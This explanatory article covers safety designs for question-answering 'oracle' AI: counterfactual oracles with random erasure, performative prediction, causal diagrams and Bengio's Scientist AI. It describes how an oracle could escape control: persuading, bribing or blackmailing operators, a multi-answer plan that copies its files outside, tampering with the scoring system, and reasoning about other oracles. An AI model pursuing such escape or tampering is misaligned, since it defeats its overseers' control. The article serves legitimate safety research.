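# Safeguards for question-answering AI: hypothetical questions, no memory between queries, and layered checks

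## What an oracle AI is and how its answers can change the world

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that can affect the world only by answering questions. It returns text or a number, and it does not operate machinery, spend money or send messages of its own. The design appeals to AI safety researchers because much of what people want from a very capable machine is forecasts and explanations, and a machine that only answers seems easier to control than one that acts. But its answers can still change the world, because people act on them. A published forecast can move market prices, and advice can lead a reader to do what the system itself cannot.

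The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle AI", according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In December 2005, Michael Wilson wrote on a mailing list that an Oracle was Bostrom's preferred option, and warned that anyone who asked one for a plan of action would be letting it optimise reality through them. Bostrom (2005) replied in *Re: Passive AI* that "preferred option" might be too strong and that he had no settled opinion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, said in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that he reconsidered the idea every year or so and asked himself how much safety it would provide. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the fullest early treatment in *Thinking Inside the Box*. They analysed methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but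 would still be potentially dangerous.

In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a new form of the idea called "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and estimates how probable statements are but has no goals. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of deep learning, and the group offered the design as an alternative to the autonomous agents that the leading AI companies were building. The design combines a world model, which generates causal theories to explain a body of data, with an inference machine, which takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X.

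The proposal acknowledges its likeness to the earlier oracles, but older work mostly imagined a finished superintelligence and asked how to contain it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), who turned the proposal into a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, instead aim to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. They call its trained part the Predictor, a function that takes a question and its context and returns a probability.

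### How answers alone can act on the world

The most obvious way for an oracle's answers to change the world is persuasion. An oracle asked why a power grid keeps failing might say it could find the fault at once with a direct connection to the control network, and a tired engineer might connect it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, list feigned benevolence, blackmail and bribery among the ways a skilled oracle could get its controllers to release it. The evidence that this would work is thin. They mention informal games in which one person plays the oracle and another the supervisor. The oracle player got released surprisingly often, but we can learn little about a machine from games between people.

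Nobody can measure the persuasive power of a system that does not yet exist, so Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one of the oracle's possible outputs would eventually lead to its release, and that release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will then produce that output, whatever the question was. They make the assumption deliberately harsh so that a design that is safe under it is also safe with a less persuasive oracle.

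Publishing a forecast can also make it true. If an oracle predicts that a share price will rise and investors believe it, they bid up the price. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, named this kind of forecast in machine learning. Their example is a bank that judges a loan applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, traces the worry about such forecasts to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would disturb the economy it described. Publishing a forecast can instead make it false, as when drivers crowd onto a road because a traffic service has predicted that it will be empty.

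An oracle faces a problem when several different forecasts would each come true if published. Accuracy then doesn't determine which one to give, and Bengio and colleagues point out that even a purely predictive system would in effect be choosing among futures. They see a related danger in any system that maximises the accuracy of its predictions over the long term, because making the world more predictable is a good way to do that.

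The remaining route is a plan spread over many answers. Suppose a company consults an oracle about its computer network. On Monday the oracle recommends a spare account for remote maintenance, on Wednesday a looser rule for outgoing traffic, and on Friday a backup schedule that copies the oracle's own files to an outside server. An administrator could reasonably approve each suggestion, but together they let a copy of the oracle out. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if reviewers trust any message of up to 5 bits, they trust any choice among 32 answers. Two oracles supplying 5 bits each can pick out one of 1,024 combined messages, and nobody has shown that all 1,024 are safe. The 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues mainly addresses this kind of harm. Its result is restricted to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, and that typically take many underestimates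 of risk, consistent with one another and sustained across many queries or users.

Unlike deliberate persuasion and piecemeal plans, a self-fulfilling forecast doesn't require anything in the system to steer towards an outcome. A forecaster that is indifferent to the outcome can still start a bank run by predicting one.

### The three pillars of agency

In the Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues draw on David Krueger and Max Tegmark to analyse what a system needs in order to steer events. They describe agency as resting on three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but fully paralysed, may be brilliant and still have none. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program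 has it because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) has no such preference if its training only fits probabilities to the data, but it acquires one if its designer arbitrarily gives one category double weight.

The authors hold that dangerous loss of control requires three pillars, which are intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act on the world), so removing any one of them would prevent most of it. The Scientist AI keeps its intelligence, which is the reason for building it. Its training aims to eliminate goal-directedness, and its design limits its affordances to reporting probabilities. The authors constrain two pillars, although one should be enough, because agency comes in degrees and safety engineering relies on redundancy. If some trace of a goal survived training, the system would still have very limited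 means to pursue it.

It is debatable how narrow the Scientist AI's affordances are. The claim that they are narrow assumes that every question has exactly one correct probability, which leaves the system nothing to choose. But a network trained with finite computing power only approximates that probability, and a question with contradictory premises has no defined probability. A user can also build an agent around the Scientist AI by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. The program as a whole is an agent, even though the Predictor inside it has not changed. The paper acknowledges this and proposes outside checks for that reason.

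### Probability and cause on the road home from a concert

Most of the safeguards depend on a few ideas from probability and the theory of causation, and one everyday example can illustrate them all. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes drivers leaving a large event who use a navigation system that predicts the fastest route. If enough of them follow the prediction, the route jams and the prediction turns out wrong. Suppose that one concert in five makes for a busy night, and that when nobody hears a forecast, the river road takes 20 minutes on a quiet night and 40 on a busy one.

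A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, written P(y | x). Say that a long queue forms at the car park exit with probability 0.8 on a busy night and 0.2 on a quiet one. A driver who sees a queue wants the reverse, the probability of a busy night given the queue, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(busy | queue) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

The starting probability of one in five is the prior, and the updated probability of one half is the Bayesian posterior. To predict the journey time, the driver averages the two possible times, weighted by their posterior probabilities: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 30 minutes. The Scientist AI is meant to do the same calculation on an enormous scale. Its hypotheses are causal theories of the world, its prior gives more weight to theories with short descriptions, and its evidence is a whole dataset. No computer can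 carry out the full sum over theories, so a neural network has to approximate the result.

A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true expectation. The most common is the negative squared error, −(F − o)², where F is the actual travel time and o is the forecast. For a driver who thinks 20 and 40 minutes are equally likely, the expected squared error is 100 + (30 − o)². The 100 comes from the uncertainty of the traffic, which no forecast can reduce, and the second term is zero only when o = 30. A forecast of 20 would double the expected squared error to 200. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's general formula, any strictly convex, differentiable function g gives a proper rule S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). Choosing g(o) = o² gives the negative squared error again, plus a term F² that the forecaster cannot affect.

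This all assumes that F does not react to o. Once a published forecast shifts the traffic, both the average and the uncertainty depend on the forecast. A forecaster can then improve its score by announcing a slightly wrong number that makes the traffic more predictable. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the best-scoring reports in such settings generally do not match the forecaster's beliefs.

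Reasoning about a forecast that changes its own target requires a distinction that conditional probability does not express. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Among nights with a queue, half are busy, and the navigation app can tell which ones from live traffic. It displays 20 minutes on quiet nights and 40 on busy ones. These displays are accurate and change nothing. But if the app displayed 20 on a busy night, extra drivers would choose the river road and the trip would take 60.

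- Seeing, P(y | x): a driver notices that the app displays 20. The trip will take 20 minutes, because the app shows that figure only on quiet nights.
- Doing, P(y | do(x)): an operator forces the app to display 20 whatever the traffic. The display now carries no news about the night, so the trip takes 20 minutes half the time and 60 the other half, 40 on average.
- Imagining, P(y_x | x′, y′): last night the app displayed 40 and the trip took 40. Had it displayed 20, the trip would have taken 60, because last night's facts show that the night was busy.

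Pearl's central claim is that information from a lower level cannot answer a question from a higher one. Records from this app, however many we had, would show only that a display of 20 goes with a fast trip home. An experiment that forced the display would reveal the jam.

Releasing an oracle's answer is an intervention, so Bengio and colleagues write it as do(answer = q). They require that adding such an intervention to a question change only the Predictor's estimates about the future. For example, forcing the app to display 20 should change the estimate of the travel time but not the estimate of how many people came to the concert.

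The word "counterfactual" can be confusing here because Pearl uses it for what would have happened, given what actually did, while in the oracle literature it often means "suppose the answer is withheld", usually in a question about the future. The "counterfactual oracle" of Armstrong and O'Rourke reports E(F | E), the expected value of F given an event E in which nobody reads the answer. Because chance alone decides when E occurs, conditioning on it gives the same result as an intervention, do(answer withheld). For the drivers in the queue, that figure is 30 minutes, which is right for a night when the app shows no answer.

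### Which safeguard closes which route

The main defence against persuasion is to remove the incentive for it. Armstrong and O'Rourke reward their oracle only on randomly chosen occasions when an automatic system scores the answer and no person sees it. The 2026 argument extends this to a general rule that training must never favour a model because of the effects its released answers would have. The rule also applies to plans spread over many answers, because training that follows it does not push a model towards the outcomes those plans would serve.

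Because forecasts can be self-fulfilling, the question needs careful wording. One option is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. The forecast then can't influence the outcome it predicts, but it describes a world in which the answer stays hidden. Another is to look for an answer that stays correct after people read it and react. This describes the world people will live in, but there may be several such answers, or none.

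If the oracle keeps no memory between questions, it is also less able to carry out a plan over many answers, because it has no record of its progress. This protection is incomplete, since the wording of a new question can reveal what happened after an earlier one.

A Guardrail estimates the harm from releasing an answer and blocks the answer if that estimate exceeds a threshold. It works on all three routes, and it is the only one of these safeguards that addresses readers who intend to use an honest, accurate answer to do harm.

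## Training an oracle on answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. They want it to stay safe even under the harsh assumption that some output e would lead to its release and so to the highest possible reward.

Shutting the oracle down every time before anyone looked at its answer would already make it safe under that assumption, because an escape message would come too late to earn anything. But a correct forecast would earn nothing either. Training would favour no answer over any other, and the oracle would be useless. The remedy is to score a few answers that people never see:

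1. An operator asks for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random device decides whether an erasure event E occurs. The probability is small, and the oracle can neither influence nor foresee the result.
3. Without an erasure, the operators shut the oracle down at once with a reward of zero, and only then read o.
4. With an erasure, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F to arrive from a source that the operators chose beforehand, and gives the oracle a reward of S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule. That ends the episode, the single run that began with the question.

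One formula covers both cases:

R = I_E · S(F, o)

The indicator I_E is 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. The operators have to shut the oracle down before they start reading, so that its episode has already ended with zero reward. If it were still running while someone read a message meant to help it escape, it could collect the reward for getting out.

### Deriving the best answer

Let ε be the probability of an erasure. An oracle that gives the answer o has an expected reward of

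E(R | o) = ε · E(S(F, o) | E, o) + (1 − ε) · 0

During an erasure nobody reads o, so o can't affect F. The expected value of F is then the same for every answer, E(F | E, o) = E(F | E), and m can stand for that fixed number. With the general scoring rule S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is strictly convex (its curve bends upwards everywhere), the expected reward becomes

E(R | o) = ε · [g(o) + (m − o)g′(o)]

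The expression in brackets is the height at m of the tangent line to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangent lines except where they touch, so the expression is less than g(m) unless o = m, when it equals g(m). The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the forecast. Because ε multiplies the whole expression, making erasures rarer shrinks the expected reward but does not change the best answer.

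The escape message e also scores badly under this formula. If people read it, they may well do what it asks, but the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero. If an erasure occurs, the formula scores the message as a forecast, and almost certainly a poor one. The oracle therefore has no incentive to send e, though it could still send it. An untrained network could produce such a message by accident, but the odds of producing a persuasive text at random are tiny. The formula scores only the forecast, so if the answer has room for extra text, that text is neither rewarded nor punished.

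The oracle must not be able to influence or predict the random draw that decides whether its answer is erased. If the score is negative squared error, an erased answer scores at most zero and usually less, while a read answer always scores zero, so an oracle that could influence the draw would do best by preventing erasures. An oracle that could only predict the draw would know when people were going to read its answer, and in those cases it would score zero whether the answer was true or false.

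One erasure can cover several questions, with the scores added together. The operators can also ask which outcome is most likely. The oracle then names an outcome x and a probability o, and the reward is I_E · S(I_{X=x}, o), where S is built from a function g that is increasing as well as convex. For any outcome it names, the oracle maximizes its expected score by stating the true probability p, which gives g(p). Because g is increasing, naming the most likely outcome gives the highest expected score. With g(o) = o², for example, naming a bidder who has a 50% chance of winning a contract gives an expected score of 0.25, and naming one with a 30% chance gives 0.09.

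### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to illustrate the gap between a forecast for the unread world and what happens once people read it. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input was a row of 26 numbers, all zero except for a one that marked the company in question, and its output was a forecast of that company's profit. When nobody saw the forecast, company number i earned 26 − i, so the first company earned 25 and the last earned nothing. When the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit changed:

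read profit = 0.7 × unread profit + 0.6 × forecast

Company 20 would earn a profit of 6 if nobody read the forecast. A fully trained oracle forecasts 6, but people read the forecast, and the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

The network learned only from erased episodes, and its mean squared error on those fell to zero. Its error on forecasts that people read did not fall to zero, and more training would not have helped, because the network already correctly predicted the profit a company makes when nobody reads the forecast. If that profit is u, the company makes 1.3u when people do read the forecast, so the forecast is too low by 0.3u. This shortfall ranges from 7.5 for the first company to zero for the last. If all 26 companies come up equally often, the mean squared error on read forecasts levels off at about 19.

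The experiment tests only the design's accuracy. None of the network's outputs offered a way to escape, and a network this small could not have worked out how to use one. The case for the design's safety rests on the argument about incentives.

Erasure also works without a reward. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a plain sequence predictor would be enough, and Armstrong (2019) answered in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it would. Such a predictor forecasts the next observation from the history of earlier ones. Each erasure adds a special marker to the history, and the predictor always makes its forecast as if the marker had just appeared.

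Without the marker, the oracle gives a second forecast, for a world in which people read the answer. The difference between the two forecasts indicates how much the answer could influence events. For company 20, the first forecast would be 6 and the second would be 10.5, which is the only figure that would come true once published. Erasure is meant to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts like the second one, so the operators would be wise to treat that forecast as a warning and keep it from the public.

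### Incentive and ability in causal diagrams

A diagram makes the case for safety easier to check. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, a 2019 paper from the AI company DeepMind, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues represent a system and its surroundings as a graph. Some nodes stand for the system's decisions, some for its reward, and the rest for facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second.

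They say that a system has an intervention incentive on a node if control over that node would raise the best reward the system can expect. They prove that a graph with a single decision allows this incentive exactly when a path along the arrows leads from the node to the reward, after any arrows that bring useless information to the decision are removed.

In ordinary question answering, people read the system's answer, so the answer affects the world. The state of the world in turn affects the system's reward, because it determines whether the answer was correct. The system therefore has both an incentive and a means to change the world.

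The counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. After someone submits a question, a biased coin toss puts the system into read mode or reward mode. In read mode, people see the answer, but the reward is always zero, so nothing that happens in the world can affect it. In reward mode, nobody sees the answer, and a machine later compares it with the truth and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The system still has an incentive to influence the world in this mode, but it can't do so through its answer.

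*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the whole design as a twin network, a diagram containing two versions of the world. People read the answer and react to it in the actual world, while nobody reads it in the counterfactual world. Only the counterfactual world determines the reward. Because no causal path leads from the actual world to the reward, the system has no incentive to influence the actual world. The coin is a practical way to train a system that fits this diagram.

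| Setting | Can the answer change the world? | Does the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question answering | Yes | Yes |
| Read mode | Yes | No |
| Reward mode | No | Yes |
| Twin network | Yes, the actual world | Only the counterfactual world does |

These results hold only if the graph includes every real influence. If the answer could affect the scoring machine, or one question could affect the next, the oracle would regain both the incentive and the means. The graphs also describe a system that already maximises its reward competently, so, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, they do not clearly show the problems of a system with limited reasoning power.

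### What rare scoring costs

With an erasure rate of 1%, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred. The learning curve for the 26 companies counts only erased episodes, so 500 episodes would take about 50,000 questions at that rate. The training signals also arrive late. An office that asks ten questions a day about share prices in three months' time would see an erasure about every ten days, and would then wait three months for the score. Raising the rate to 10% would give ten times as many signals, but the office would lose one answer in ten, possibly including those it needed most.

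Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call this kind of training expensive and slow, and say it loses chances to learn. They also note an advantage over training on a fixed set of past records, which is that the erased answers are a random sample of those the oracle gives in use, including forecasts that would have affected events if people had read them. A developer could combine the two by training on past records first and then using erased questions to keep the oracle up to date.

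Every question also needs an automatic way of scoring the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and the scoring system receives the result. The operators therefore have to commit to running the trial before they know whether they will see the answer. Some questions take too long to score. Everitt and colleagues mention asking for the best way to secure a healthy climate in 100 years, where the score would arrive a century later, too late to use for training.

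This requirement is easy to miss. Armstrong ran a contest with $1,000 in prizes for good questions to put to an oracle, and had to remind entrants when announcing a deadline that each question must come with an automated check. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best entries for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Suppose a laboratory asks what report its staff would write after a year on a problem. At an erasure rate of 1%, the staff have to do the work for about one question in a hundred, and for the rest the laboratory gets a forecast of the report straight away. But the scoring system then has to compare two long texts, which requires a much more complicated program than subtracting two numbers does.

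### Why an erased question must stay unanswered

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle after an erasure, which operators would naturally do because they still want the answer. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of the two oracles' answers. The operators want the first oracle to forecast E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when nobody reads either answer. But its score depends on what happens after E₁ alone, when people usually go on to read the second oracle's answer.

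Company 20 makes the damage visible. Suppose that the operators consult a second oracle only when the first answer is erased, and that both erasure rates are 1%. The second oracle forecasts 6. People read that forecast 99 times in 100, and the profit is then 7.8. Otherwise it is 6. The first oracle's best answer is the average of the two:

0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.782

In the ordinary case, when nothing is erased, people therefore read a forecast of about 7.8 instead of 6, and the profit rises to about 8.9. The forecast climbs further if the operators keep asking until an answer comes through and the same network answers every time. Each erased answer is then scored in a world where people read another answer from that network. Raising the forecast raises the profit that the next forecast has to match, and training settles only at 10.5. The oracle now makes self-fulfilling forecasts, although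 its reward formula has not changed.

A rule against repeating questions is hard to enforce. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to rephrase a question or split it into parts. More generally, answers to different questions can be logically connected. If an erasure hides the forecast of a company's profit, asking about its dividend the next day may reveal most of the forecast.

A reader of *Oracle paper*, the forum post that announced the design, suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers would be erased too, so that nobody would need to forbid repeat questions. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be forecasting a very strange world. If the erasure rate is ε, the chance that n attempts are all erased is εⁿ, which is one in a million for three attempts at 1%. The questioner in that world would probably be very frustrated, and their odd behaviour would shape every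 forecast. He thought it better to lower the erasure rate and forbid asking again. This would slow learning even further, since a rate of 0.1% leaves one training signal per thousand questions.

### Later questions, tampering and other oracles

Another reader of *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that answers every question with an escape message. Eventually someone would read one and release the oracle, which would then collect the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic, meaning it covers a single question, and that the episode ends before anyone reads the message. The reader objected that this assumes a cooperative AI. Armstrong answered that the designers supply the reward, so they can define it to end with the episode and train the oracle accordingly.

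This reply settles what the reward is, but not what the trained network will optimise for. Rubi and Johannes note that several policies can fit the same training data equally well. One policy might maximise accuracy over all the questions the oracle will ever answer, and would score better with a rapid stream of easy ones. Another might minimise total error, and would score better with fewer questions. Under either policy, the oracle could distort today's forecast to change tomorrow's questions, even if the forecast is about a world where nobody reads it. Rubi and Johannes find it plausible that training produces a network that optimises only its answer to the current question, but know of no way to check this or make it more likely.

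Random erasure offers some protection here. The oracle cannot tell which answers will be erased, so it can't limit its distortions to the answers that people read. Any habit of sacrificing accuracy will also appear in the scored sample, where training discourages it. The protection is weak against rare behaviour. At an erasure rate of 1%, a distortion that occurs once in 10,000 answers appears in the scored sample only about once per million questions, and the oracle might need only one successful message to escape.

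Tampering could also defeat the design. The oracle has to run for some time to produce an answer, and during that time it might copy itself elsewhere or interfere with the shutdown. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming perfect confinement, so that the oracle can affect anything only through its answer. Their incentive argument also depends on the oracle being unable to manipulate the scoring system. That system is a physical machine, and an answer that corrupted it might earn a perfect score. Nobody would notice anything odd in the answer, because the design forbids people to read it. Everitt and colleagues cite a related weakness in Super Mario, where the right sequence of moves can make the game environment run arbitrary code. In principle, this would let a program playing the game rewrite its own score.

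The best defence is to make the scoring very simple. The system can keep the answer in isolated memory, record the true value independently, and subtract one number from the other. This leaves much less to attack than a human reader does. It works less well for questions about long texts, because comparing them takes a complicated program. Training can't remove the problem either, because a network that aims for accuracy and one that aims for a high recorded score behave identically until the second finds a way to tamper.

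Other oracles can undo the design even without tampering. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but allows for the effect of the other's. If two oracles forecast company 20's profit this way, a forecast of 6 from one leads the other to forecast 7.8, which leads the first to forecast 8.88, and so on up to 10.5. Erasing both answers on the same occasions would bring the forecasts back to 6, but to do this, rival companies would have to agree to share a random device. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the oracles would have to forecast a world in which no oracle can exist, and nobody knows how to train for that.

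A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested that an oracle might treat its own answer as evidence about other oracles. Suppose certain answers make it more likely that all later oracles go free, for instance because one freed oracle takes power and releases the rest. An oracle might reason that if it gives such an answer, earlier oracles with similar designs probably did too. Its answer cannot change what they did, but giving it raises the oracle's estimate of the chance that somebody will free it in the moments before shutdown. Ending the episode early does not remove this incentive, because the release would come before the end.

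An oracle that considers only what its answer causes would not reason this way. Rubi and Johannes hope that training produces such oracles by default, but they note that a clever oracle of the other kind would give the same answers during training. The incentive to reason this way also depends on the erasure rate. Suppose an oracle values release as much as the score it loses by giving a useless forecast. At an erasure rate of 1%, it loses that score only one time in a hundred, so an answer from K is worthwhile if it raises the estimated chance of release by more than about one percentage point. At 0.1%, a tenth of a point is enough. Lowering the erasure rate, as Armstrong recommends, therefore strengthens the incentive.

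## Training without rewarding an answer's effects

An oracle that learns through erasures trains on its own live answers, so a few of those answers must stay hidden. Bengio and colleagues instead train their Predictor on a fixed collection of past records and never on its live answers, so nothing people later do with those answers can influence training. Every record can supply a training signal, which removes the main drawback of erasure.

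Bengio explained the reasoning in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said earlier researchers thought the only way to train an oracle was to reward it for good predictions. But a system rewarded for its accuracy over the whole future could gain by lying today, for instance to get more computing power. This criticism applies to an oracle whose developers keep training it on the results of its published forecasts, but not to the counterfactual oracle, whose reward ends with each question.

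### A fixed dataset and a single target

Training starts from a prior P₀, which favours simpler causal theories, and a dataset Dₙ of n records. Together they determine the Bayesian posterior, Pₙ = P₀(· | Dₙ). The training loss J measures how far the Predictor Q is from that posterior:

J(Q) = 0 if Q = Pₙ, and J(Q) > 0 otherwise

The target answer to every question therefore depends only on the prior and the data, not on what anyone wants to happen. It may still be wrong if the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues require this independence of J but leave a concrete design to later work. They also assume that nobody has picked the records to produce a posterior that would steer events.

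A suitable loss is not enough, because developers make other choices during training. They usually save many versions of a network, called checkpoints, and keep the best one. The authors therefore require that the loss, the rule that updates the network, and the choice of checkpoint use no signal about the effects of released answers.

A developer can select a self-fulfilling forecaster when choosing between checkpoints, even if the loss never rewarded self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a developer publishes forecasts for company 20 from the erasure experiment, using two checkpoints on different occasions, and keeps the more accurate checkpoint. The first forecasts 6, people read the forecast, and the company earns 7.8. The second forecasts 10.5, the only figure that comes true once published, so the developer keeps it. Under the ban, the developer must compare the checkpoints on the fixed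 data instead.

The Predictor may still learn to forecast what its own answers would cause. The ban only stops developers from using those effects to decide which Predictor to train or keep. If the effects of an answer later become known, they can enter a larger dataset for the next training run, as ordinary records. Within a run, one way to keep forecasts of the future from distorting beliefs about the past is to split the loss:

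J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

The first term trains beliefs about the past, such as why a bank failed last year. The second trains forecasts that build on those beliefs. The operator sg, short for "stop-gradient", treats the beliefs about the past as constants in the second term, so a forecasting error cannot change the Predictor's beliefs about why the bank failed. The authors have not yet shown that this split satisfies their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

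### How selection among copies revealed a hidden incentive

Older experiments support the ban on choosing versions by their effects. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can improve their scores by changing the data they will later have to predict. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive to change the data "hidden" if the system learns as though the incentive were not there.

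Their simplest test has two random targets, each with an average of zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if the system forecasts more than 0.5 for one target, the other stops varying on the next step. If both targets have a variance of 1, honest forecasts give an expected squared error of 2 per step. A forecast just above 0.5 for one target raises its error to 1.25 and cuts the other's to zero, for a total of 1.25.

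Ordinary training, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its current error, almost never taught networks to sacrifice accuracy now for easier targets later. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a network in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the networks often learned to do this, even though the error formula had not changed.

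A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by one point. The designers set the program to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect. Simple training produced defectors, but selection among copies often produced cooperators.

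Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed in three of five runs even without selection among copies. In those runs, it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. The program mostly repeated its previous move, so it tended to cooperate just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. This led it to overestimate the value of cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited another. This mostly worked in two small tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. It did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests and drove out some types of user more quickly. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy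 above 60%, so a test on weak systems could have missed it.

These were toy problems, but they show that an incentive can stay hidden under one training method and appear under another with the same loss. A fixed dataset gives the Scientist AI a stronger defence than rotation does, because the network cannot change its own training data during the run. The incentive could still return between runs. If a company releases a new Predictor every year and builds on whichever design had the most successful forecasts, it is selecting for the forecasts' effects, even if no single run rewards them.

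### Recording claims as claims

A fixed dataset can still teach a network to imitate human goals, because people with goals wrote most of the text in it. A language model trained to continue such text also learns how people plead, bargain and lie. Developers then usually train the model to please users as an assistant. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes flattery and unintended goals to this step. LawZero is the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI.

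Bengio and colleagues want to change the data before training begins. Their procedure, "epistemic contextualization", marks each record as one of two things:

- A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody has run, or a proven statement.
- A communication act records that a particular source said something, along with the place and date.

The dataset records most text as a communication act, meaning that someone said it. When the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the dataset records that the society made this claim on its website in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. This also works for text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", because it is still a fact that somebody said it.

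A robot in a novel might vow to do anything to avoid being switched off. An ordinary language model learns to produce that line in similar contexts. The Scientist AI instead learns that the novel contains the line, and looks for an explanation, such as the novelist's wish to frighten readers. The desire to stay switched on is then a fact about a character, and learning that fact doesn't require the Predictor to share the desire.

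The Predictor also has to judge whether claims are true, or it could only report what people say. A component called the Explainer proposes unobserved facts that might account for a record. Whenever a source claims X, the Explainer has to include "X is true" among the candidates, and the Predictor has to give it a probability. Suppose the prior probability that a drug works is 0.3. Its manufacturer would announce that it works with probability 0.95 if it does and 0.8 if it doesn't. An independent laboratory would report success with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.1 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives

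P(works | manufacturer's claim) = 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.56) ≈ 0.34

P(works | laboratory's claim) = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07) ≈ 0.77

The two sources make the same claim, but the manufacturer's claim barely changes the estimate. Users can then get the Predictor's own estimate by phrasing their question as a factual statement, such as "the drug works". If they ask what someone would say about the drug, the Predictor forecasts that person's words instead.

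This may not work outside mathematics and science. Verified facts are scarce in politics and psychology, so the Predictor would have to learn the factual form from proofs, programs and measurements and then apply it to people. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, could imagine this generalising well or "completely falling apart". Bengio answered that if it failed, the Predictor would be unsure and give probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be a safe failure, but it isn't guaranteed, because a network can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar questions. In the 2026 argument, this is an assumption for experiments to check, for example by testing whether answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated.

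The procedure is also only a list of requirements so far, with no finished algorithm. The network might encode beliefs that never appear in its natural-language output, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge.

### Relabelling equally likely futures

The ban on signals from deployment is a rule about the training code. Bengio and colleagues also want a mathematical test of whether training depends on the future. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes consequence invariance as a property of training that prevents feedback about downstream outcomes. The formal version of this property uses symmetry.

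A relabelling σ swaps possible futures that the prior considers equally likely, and leaves the past alone. One example swaps heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin, along with everything that would follow from each toss. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answer before and after any such relabelling:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The posterior Pₙ passes this test. It is a ratio of two prior probabilities, P₀(x, y, Dₙ) / P₀(x, Dₙ), and a relabelling changes neither of them. A partly trained network will usually fail, because its errors are lopsided. The authors therefore impose the condition on the training process. Let ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁) be the probability that a training step turns one Predictor into another. They require

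ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

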